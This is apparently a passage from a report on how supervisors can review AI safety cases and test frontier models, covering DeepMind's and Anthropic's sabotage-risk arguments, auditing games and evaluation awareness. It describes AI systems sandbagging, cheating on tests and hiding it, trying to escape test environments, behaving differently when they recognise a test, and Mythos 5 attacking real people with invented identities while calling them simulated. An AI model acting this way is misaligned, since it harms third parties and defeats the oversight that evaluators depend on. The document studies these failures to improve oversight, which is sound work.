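They also couldn't tell which system the claim covered. The AI on its own can only produce text, but when connected to tools, memory and internal databases, it can change software and look up how people monitor it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs software on billions of devices. An AI with access to the update process for Android phones could do far more damage than one that helps a few researchers.

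Some of these gaps matter only if DeepMind relied on the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini. The reviewers could not establish whether it did, or whether the document was mainly research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is the right standard for a supervisor but may be stricter than the one DeepMind meant the document to meet. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and said that most public justifications for releasing an AI system were less explicit.

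The review also came too late to inform the decision to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it could still help with the next argument. It took three months and appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case. DeepMind had expected its conclusion to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for about four months.

### Listing the dangers independently

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for dangers the developer missed by each writing a list alone before seeing the developer's, then comparing the lists as a group. They didn't fully manage this themselves because they had all read DeepMind's paper before brainstorming.

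DeepMind had considered sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers added dangers that involve no scheming. For example, staff who increasingly rely on AI may stop understanding their work well enough to notice when something is wrong. A coding assistant might change a setting in Google's cloud service that passes every check but causes a widespread failure when traffic rises. Or a researcher might run a test in a supposedly isolated environment but leave it with powerful login credentials and an open internet connection.

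Something close to that last scenario had happened three months before the review appeared, in one of the incidents where Claude openly attacked real organisations from a misconfigured test. Anthropic had not yet found the incident when the review came out. The damage was far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so the incident doesn't refute DeepMind's argument. But it shows that independent brainstorming can identify a real danger, and that an AI system can cause harm outside a company without stealth if the company's controls are off.

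### Checking each step

Two members of the team each took one branch of the argument, looked for reasons to doubt every step, and then criticised each other's work. They concentrated on the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. If that's true, DeepMind only needs to show that Gemini lacks one of them. If either ability is enough, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both.

Suppose, for illustration, that after the tests there is still a 10 percent chance that Gemini has the stealth and an independent 20 percent chance that it has the awareness. The chance that it has both is 2 percent, and the chance that it has at least one is 28 percent. The same test results are therefore much less reassuring if DeepMind is wrong that harm requires both.

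The reviewers argued that one ability might sometimes be enough. A system with little situational awareness could learn about its surroundings from the instructions, files and saved notes that people give it. A system with little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The chances may also not be independent, since a system that recognised the tests and deliberately failed them would appear to lack both abilities.

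DeepMind cited "expert consensus" to support the need for situational awareness. The reviewers checked its two sources and found that they supported a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Neither established that the "basic" level was the right minimum. A supervisor could make this check without special tools or the developer's help, and it is often worthwhile because readers who don't follow a citation can mistake it for evidence.

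### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the argument?

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the damage without anyone hiding anything.

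Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't count as an example. CrowdStrike's loss does count, though it might not under DeepMind's vaguer standard of significant harm to humanity.

The larger problem is that both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about sabotage. CrowdStrike refutes DeepMind's sentence as written, since people under ordinary oversight caused more than $1 billion of damage. But it isn't strong evidence against the underlying claim that oversight stops nearly everyone who wants to cause such damage. Suppose that one software update in ten million would pass a company's checks and then crash computers around the world. If honest engineers release enough updates, one of them will eventually release an update like this by accident. A saboteur has to work out which update would do this, and may be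 caught while trying.

On the other hand, a saboteur who did find such an update would need very little stealth, because the update would look like ordinary work until it caused damage. Finding it would take programming skill, which a test of stealth may not measure. DeepMind had similarly acknowledged that a system with superhuman coding ability might cause harm without triggering oversight.

A case of deliberate wrongdoing would make a better counter-example. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing out unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader who had disguised them with fake transactions. The bank's controls had raised more than 70 alerts, and staff had accepted Kerviel's explanations or failed to follow up. It seems at least as likely that the bank was bad at responding to alerts as that Kerviel was unusually good at deception, though DeepMind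 could argue the latter. How much stealth a saboteur needs depends on how good the oversight is, and DeepMind's safety case did not describe that oversight in any detail.

The accidents therefore weaken DeepMind's claim that a scheming system would need to be as stealthy as the best humans, but they don't show that Gemini could have caused severe harm on purpose with the stealth it had.

### Recording doubts and weighing the evidence

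A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. The reviewers numbered each defeater and attached it to the relevant step, so a developer could see exactly what to answer. The developer can answer with new evidence, or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise it can accept the doubt as a remaining risk, but then it should say how large that risk is and why it is acceptable.

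DeepMind had already identified at least nine of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. For example, it noted that AI systems act faster than people and may have more opportunities to cause harm, that staff might oversee AI-written code less carefully because there is so much of it, and that its tests might not resemble real sabotage. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. A supervisor should press a developer on such omissions but not penalise it for listing many defeaters, because penalties would give developers a reason to leave doubts out.

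The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the likelihood ratio again. They considered whether the tests measured the right ability, how clearly Gemini had done badly, and how far that result would apply in real use.

| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Broad claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini does not robustly show it on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | Gemini lacks it in real use | Weak |
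| Situational awareness | Current systems do not reliably show it on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate | They lack it in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on broad claims, but DeepMind had mostly tested the AI on its own. Once deployed, it would have tools, memory and instructions that could make up for what it lacked. The tests also overlapped, so five results on stealth were weaker evidence than five independent results would have been.

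Barrett and colleagues reported these judgements in words because they found the numbers too subjective. For example, suppose one reviewer thinks a bad result on a stealth test is 3 times as likely if Gemini lacks the ability as if it has it, and another thinks it is 1.5 times as likely. If the five tests are independent, the combined ratios are 243 and about 8. If the tests all measure much the same thing, the ratios stay close to 3 and 1.5. A supervisor could get almost any ratio between 1.5 and 243 by choosing different assumptions.

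The two people who did this work found it useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they had little direct use for the results. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had already shown in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) that published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument could give implausible answers. A calculation can still show a reviewer which assumption matters most, as with the 2 and 28 percent above, but it shouldn't decide whether a safety case passes.

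### Building a counter-case

A long list of defeaters can leave a decision-maker unsure whether any of them matters. Reviewers can organise the strongest defeaters into a counter-case, an argument with its own conclusion, usually that the evidence doesn't justify deployment. Showing this is easier than showing that the system is dangerous, and it is enough to send the developer back for more work.

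The reviewers raised three objections. The first was that the tests could not establish that Gemini lacked the two abilities, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The second was that DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight, because people get tired of alerts, trust automated systems too readily and may face more output than they can read. The third was that testing the finished product is never enough. Aviation and nuclear regulators also want evidence about how a company designs, builds and operates its systems.

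These arguments differ in how much they would help a supervisor. DeepMind could answer most of the argument about oversight by describing who checks the system's work, how much they check and how often they miss a planted problem. The demand for proof that an AI system isn't sandbagging is harder to meet, because nobody yet has a method for providing it. Most of the argument about product testing applies to every frontier developer, so it may be a good reason for stricter rules, but it can't help a supervisor decide which of two safety cases is better.

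The reviewers spotted many of the main problems on their first read of the paper, and the more experienced members spotted more. They wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before continuing. A supervisor could save much of the four person-months this way, but would still need the later work to find dangers outside the developer's list and to test the counter-examples. The review didn't use planted faults, so nobody knows what the six reviewers missed.

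### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment in October 2025, March 2026 and October 2026. In the first two reviews, it could follow up on the argument by asking Anthropic's staff or consulting its materials, which Barrett's team could not do with DeepMind.

The first concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the risk from these systems was very low but not fully negligible. It relied on three main claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the conclusion and the first claim, and mostly agreed with the other two.

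Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4's written reasoning would have revealed deceptive aims. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic argued that a system that couldn't hide complex reasoning would have given itself away if it had such aims. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be simple enough to be "instinctual". A system may need many written steps to plan the sabotage of an experiment, but it might need none to recognise a test and behave well. Monitors that read its reasoning would then find nothing, even if it was bad at hiding complicated plans. METR still thought this was unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and past experience with earlier systems.

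METR found smaller gaps with the same method. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a system to ignore its rules, as evidence that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a highly capable system might be just as easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 would gain little by hiding its abilities, since the company would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR pointed out that a misaligned system might hide its abilities to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

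The review also changed the document. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR called an issue significant if it created real doubt about a claim, and critical if it was likely to change the conclusion. It found no critical issues. Some of the reduction reflects better evidence and explanation, but someone who read only the published document would not know how much weaker the first draft was. This matters to a supervisor because a firm whose draft had six significant issues may make similar mistakes in documents that nobody reviews.

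Comparing editions can also reveal changes in scope. The 2025 report considered nine pathways to catastrophe, including one in which an AI system could sabotage its developer through leaks. The August 2026 report considered eight and omitted that one. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a reviewer should ask for it.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report and advised readers to use its review of the first version, which covered the argument as originally submitted. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour that was found in other ways, and METR suspected there was more.

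METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible to consider, but the evidence didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the system. A few weeks without a major incident also provide little evidence about rare failures. METR had some evidence of its own, including measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete and early results from unpublished tests.

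By October 2026 METR's criticism was much stronger. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument in the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the AI systems' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

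METR accepted Anthropic's rating all three times, but it relied more and more on reasons outside Anthropic's argument. Limited capabilities protect people only until the developer trains a more capable system. If METR is right, Anthropic will need a better argument for its later systems even if its safeguards get no worse.

### How far experts agree

When one reviewer accepts a safety case and another rejects it, a supervisor can't calculate who is right, so it would help to know how often competent people disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better proposal. It estimates that a human judge would match the experts' label 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

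A rough calculation suggests what 77 percent might mean. Assume that each pair has a right answer, that every expert finds it with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that a label is one expert's opinion. Two experts then agree either because both are right or because both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives a q of about 87 percent. On the same assumptions, the majority view of three experts would be right about 95 percent of the time. That would be a good reason to use a panel instead of one reviewer, but AI safety experts, like the developers, probably share too many assumptions for their errors to be independent.

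Choosing the better of two proposals also differs from judging a safety case, because the reviewer usually has nothing to compare the case with and must decide whether it is good enough. The 77 percent figure is therefore a reason to expect honest disagreement between reviewers, but it doesn't measure how much they would disagree. A supervisor could measure that by giving the same safety case to two teams that don't talk to each other and comparing both their defeaters and their verdicts.

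AI systems might make such reviews cheaper, but so far they are poor judges of this kind of work. The best system that Baig and colleagues tried matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer systems scored close to chance and a third scored below it. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August assessment of misalignment. Given these test results, a supervisor should give that review little weight, particularly since the assessment depends on whether Claude systems can hide things from the people who check them.

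## Testing the AI system itself

Barrett and colleagues could show that DeepMind's argument depends on Gemini lacking certain capabilities, but finding out whether Gemini lacks them requires testing it. Two government bodies run such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Neither is a supervisor, because neither can order a developer to change its system. AISI gets access to systems before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

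### From a claim to a test

Suppose a safety case claims that an AI system can't break into a company's network without human help. An evaluator works out what the system would have to do to make the claim false, builds tasks that need the same skills, and decides in advance what score would count against the claim. The evaluator then runs the tests and compares the results with the developer's. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes much the same sequence, though setting thresholds in advance was still a goal when AISI wrote it.

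AISI planned to test in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If they suggest a jump in a dangerous ability, staff spend a week or two manually trying to get the system to perform better. In the most serious cases, experts spend several weeks attacking the system or measuring how much it helps people with a harmful task. This saves effort, but experts may never examine a danger that the automated tests miss. AISI called it an open question how well results from one tier predict results from the next.

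The evaluators also have to choose which version to test. If a developer claims that its system lacks an ability, the evaluators should switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, since a blocked answer doesn't show what the system could have done. If the developer claims that the filters work, they should test the version that the public gets. A developer that reports a low score from a filtered system has tested the filters, even if it claims in its safety case that the system lacks the ability.

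After its first year of testing, AISI thought the science was not advanced enough for its tests to certify that a system was safe. It thought checking developers' claims was a more realistic purpose for them.

### Where the governments' figures differed

The Chinese company DeepSeek published results suggesting that its V4 Pro system was about as capable as American systems released two months earlier. In May 2026, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). Anyone can download V4 Pro, so CAISI ran it on servers it chose. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test, to make sure that any lower scores didn't come from a faulty set-up.

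| Test | Access to the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | Public | 96% | 95% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Not public | 44% | 60% |
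| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | Shared with a few outsiders | 46% | 63% |

The gap is widest on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report left out. V4 Pro may have seen some public questions during training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking exercises are public too. DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests on which V4 Pro did well. CAISI avoided this problem by choosing its tests before it saw any results.

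To combine the tests, CAISI used a statistical method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each task together:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then measured ability on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four. The result depends on the choice of tests. AISI tested only hacking and found V4 Pro and another Chinese system, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the leading systems.

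Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed that it was probably the strongest freely downloadable system for programming, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but never refused in ten exercises that required it to build a working attack on a web browser's software.

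In both cases the developer had overstated its system's ability. Overstating helps to sell a system, but in a safety case a developer gains by understating. CAISI's method would catch some understatement too, such as a developer reporting only the tests on which its system did badly. But a low score is less conclusive than a high one, because the system might have done better if the evaluator had asked differently or if it had tried harder.

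### From a score to a safety claim

These results make it easier to judge the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart say a developer has to justify before treating a low score as evidence of safety. One assumption is that the tests cover the danger. A supervisor who had seen only GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious requests would have thought its safeguards fairly good. Anthropic made a similar mistake before the incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations. It had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

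Another assumption is that the evaluators have drawn out the system's full ability. Even a small choice about instructions can affect the score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a particular set of instructions from Z.ai. The number of attempts also matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, an evaluator who made only five attempts would have had a 59 percent chance of seeing no success, and might have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't complete the attack.

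Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption is easier to defend for misuse by people than for a system acting on its own. To test for misuse, evaluators can give themselves advantages that a criminal lacks, such as access to a version of the system without safety training. If they still can't get dangerous help from it, a criminal probably can't either. For a system that might act on its own aims, evaluators have to find the real limit of its ability, and nobody knows how to show they have reached it.

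A system can also score too high by cheating. AISI gave five leading systems hacking tasks to see whether they would cheat, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did. Most did not admit it when asked. A supervisor who wants to know how dangerous a system is should therefore read how it solved a task as well as count its successes.

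The test must also resemble real use. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network against attack and planted no weaknesses for the AI systems to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

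The attack was easier than it would be at a real company because no security staff were responding, AISI had switched off one of the protections in Windows, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the systems a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, the systems might have done better with better tools, more money or a human guide. A supervisor can't calculate the net effect of these differences. Still, the result refutes a claim that these systems can't attack a well-defended network of this kind unaided. A failure in the same conditions would have been much weaker evidence for such a claim.

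An older system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same network. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers who watch for early signs of a dangerous ability assume the signs will appear well before the ability does. Someone who looked only at whether a system took control of Zero Energy would have seen no success from GPT-5.6 Sol and then complete success from GPT-6 Astra. Counting the steps each system completed, as in the Kimi K3 test, would be more likely to give a warning.

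Supervisors also tend to assume that later versions of a system will behave like the one they tested. Anthropic put several of its systems in simulated programming jobs and counted the runs in which each tried to leave its test environment without permission.

| AI system | Runs with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
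| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

The rate fell from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, so an observer would have expected Mythos 5 to do better still. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response was to stop. Tests at the time found that the two versions differed in alignment by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the version without the practice tasks more useful, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less well aligned. A supervisor using the same tests would have had little reason to object to the choice.

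### Planted faults

Evaluators usually can't say how many faults they miss, because nobody knows what faults a system has. A planted-fault test avoids this problem. One group trains a fault into an AI system, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. AI researchers call this an auditing game.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game in which Anthropic gave four teams three days to find an AI system's hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting their supposed biases. Three teams could examine the system's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the system messages and read its answers, and it failed.

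Evaluators may well need access to a system's internals, but this result is only weak evidence that they do. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents that the researchers had written to give the system its objective, and searching that data was one of the methods the teams used. A developer that causes misalignment by accident won't have written such documents for evaluators to find.

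The game used a single flaw, so three successes out of four don't mean that auditors find 75 percent of hidden objectives. People can't play again once they know the answer, but AI systems can, because each new copy starts with no memory of the last game. Repeated games can therefore measure an AI system's detection rate, though still only for that one flaw. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator found the same hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts. When another AI system combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent.

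*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes AISI's game, in which its researchers trained some of ten AI systems to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those systems but could not do so reliably. Reading the systems' answers was not enough. Detectors based on the systems' internal activity showed more promise but also made mistakes.

AISI did not calculate detection rates, because it had one team and only ten systems. Even a perfect performance would have proved fairly little. If examiners catch all n planted faults, the 95 percent lower bound on the share they would catch in general is

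0.05^(1/n)

If examiners find all five of five faults, they can claim with 95 percent confidence only that their catch rate is at least 55 percent. To claim at least 95 percent, they would have to find 59 out of 59, and the faults would have to be different enough to count as separate trials. They would also need to test enough honest systems to measure the false alarm rate, since a team could catch every sandbagger by accusing every system, and the likelihood ratio depends on both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

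AISI's team had more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. A small amount of extra training on the test task, sometimes with only one correct example, consistently restored the full performance of sandbagging systems. It didn't reveal which systems were sandbagging, because it sometimes improved honest systems too. But a supervisor who wants to know how dangerous a system could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, as long as the final score reflects its full ability. The evaluator does need permission to train the system and at least one correct answer, which may not exist for a task that no human can do.

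### What a look inside adds

Interpretability researchers try to work out what an AI system is doing from its internal activity. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into patterns that people can often label, such as a pattern that becomes active when the system reads about fraud. Some of the successful teams in Anthropic's game used a sparse autoencoder. In AISI's game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and some other internal methods only after learning which systems were sandbagging. They warn that a method that works when people know the answer might not have worked before they knew it.

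A larger comparison is less favourable to interpretability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) consists of 56 systems, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it won't admit to. An AI investigator used different sets of tools to look for these behaviours. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for asking the system a wide variety of questions. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator much, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of what they showed. Human experts might use them better.

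Researchers have also tried these methods on a fault that nobody planted. After Mythos 5 attacked real computers while writing that it was in a simulation, Anthropic examined the system's internal activity to see whether it believed this. The evidence weakly suggested that the system was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Anthropic learned more by editing the transcript and running the system again. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, and the system made more admissions when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

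The case for giving evaluators access to a system's internals rests on only a few experiments. A supervisor can still reasonably ask for this access, because a system that can give misleading answers may have less control over its internal activity than over its answers. But if an interpretability tool finds no problem, that doesn't yet justify much confidence that the system isn't hiding one.

### Knowing that it is a test

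AISI has tried to measure how well AI systems recognise its own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four systems work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of these judged all the ones they read to be false alarms.

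The researchers measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a system mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test, and by asking systems directly to tell tests from real use. Their examples of real use were records of AISI staff working with an AI programming assistant.

| Unprompted mentions of a possible test | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
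| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (early version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at recognising them when asked. The number of mentions is therefore a poor guide to what a system can notice. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't read its private reasoning, where a mention would be most likely. A system that mentions a test also doesn't necessarily believe it is in one, since systems often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the work were real.

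Souly and colleagues distinguished two kinds of clue that a system is being tested. The first is unrealistic behaviour by a simulated user or computer, which they largely fixed. When they ran ordinary programming tasks in their simulation, the best system could tell the results from real use only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The second is the task itself. Systems could still recognise the sabotage tests because few people ask an AI to work on something so sensitive.

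Better simulation won't remove that second kind of clue. Souly and colleagues argue that the clue may do limited harm, since a system that finds such a task suspicious in a test should find it equally suspicious in real use and behave the same way. This argument holds for a system that reacts to suspicion alone, but not for one that waits until it is confident that nobody is watching. AISI acknowledges that its tests might miss such a system. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also openly refused many of the tasks, which isn't sabotage but left AISI with fewer cases in which they did the work and could have sabotaged it.

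Interpretability may help here. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic described suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising tests. The system then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, although interfering with a system's internals can have other effects too.

AISI and Anthropic each studied an incident in which Mythos 5 targeted real people during a test. Newer Claude systems behaved better in simulations of such incidents, but in October 2026 the two organisations disagreed about whether this came from better training or from recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In Anthropic's simulation of an earlier incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about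 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer systems took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against disregarding bad behaviour on the grounds that the system knew nothing was real. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' systems gave similar results. A system that calls things simulated whenever this suits its task may do so in real use as well. Supervisors should therefore count bad behaviour against a system even when it recognised the test, but give it little credit for good behaviour in such a test.

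### Volkswagen

Car regulators have dealt with a product that could detect their test. For decades they measured exhaust in a laboratory by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it, so the cars passed for years.

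In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. It expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to show European regulators what was possible. The engineers drove the cars through cities, over hills and along motorways with portable measuring equipment on board. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars met the limit in the laboratory.

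The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the emissions limit on the road. Without that result, Volkswagen could have argued that real driving pushes every diesel over the limit, or that the portable equipment was faulty. A supervisor of AI developers would need a similar comparison, because most systems will behave somewhat differently in tests and in use for innocent reasons.

The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator then tested updated cars on the road and in the laboratory. In one experiment it repeatedly ran a single part of the standard routine, and emissions rose as the run went on. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. When regulators made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 cars without a proper explanation, it admitted that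 the software existed. The admission came in September 2015, 16 months after the engineers published their report. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The regulators found the problem by measuring the same thing in and out of the test, then changing the test slightly to see whether the result held. They did not have to understand the software. Someone evaluating an AI system can use both methods, for example by comparing its behaviour in tests with records of its real work, and by altering test details that shouldn't matter.

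But the Jetta exceeded the emissions limit on every kind of road, so a few journeys were enough to reveal the problem. An AI system that does something dangerous once in a million tasks would probably behave well in a similarly small number of tests. Exhaust is also easy to measure, whereas a sabotaged experiment may look like an honest mistake. Some people at Volkswagen knew about the software and eventually explained it, but an AI system could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer knowing.

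### When the test does the damage

Driving a Jetta on a public road put nobody at unusual risk. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to let it work on the open internet, which AISI did in July 2026. To compare two simulated networks, AISI had seven AI systems attack them in a total of 122 runs. It gave the systems internet access because a real attacker would have it, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

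In ten of the runs, the systems took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it said that the margin for avoiding harm had sometimes been narrow and had depended on people being careful.

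Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent, as affected. This is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. In some runs, the model found and reused accounts from an earlier run, so those runs were not independent. In others, AISI's instructions mistakenly implied that there was no permitted way to finish the task. However, Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

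The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had not been monitoring the tests themselves as they ran. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, less capable systems and admitted that it had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough. It had changed the system but kept the old risk assessment, which is much the same mistake an inspector would look for at a developer.

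Outside experts drew different lessons about AI from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and put more weight on the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, was more worried that systems from several developers kept using methods that nobody had authorised. Both can be right, since the open connection explains how the systems reached real people but not why they deceived them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the common failure in this and other recent incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

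*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring during tests. For about two months, one of the few governments able to test AI systems for their most dangerous hacking abilities was not doing so in full. A supervisor that depends on its own tests would need a second evaluator, or a rule about what developers may release while testing has stopped.

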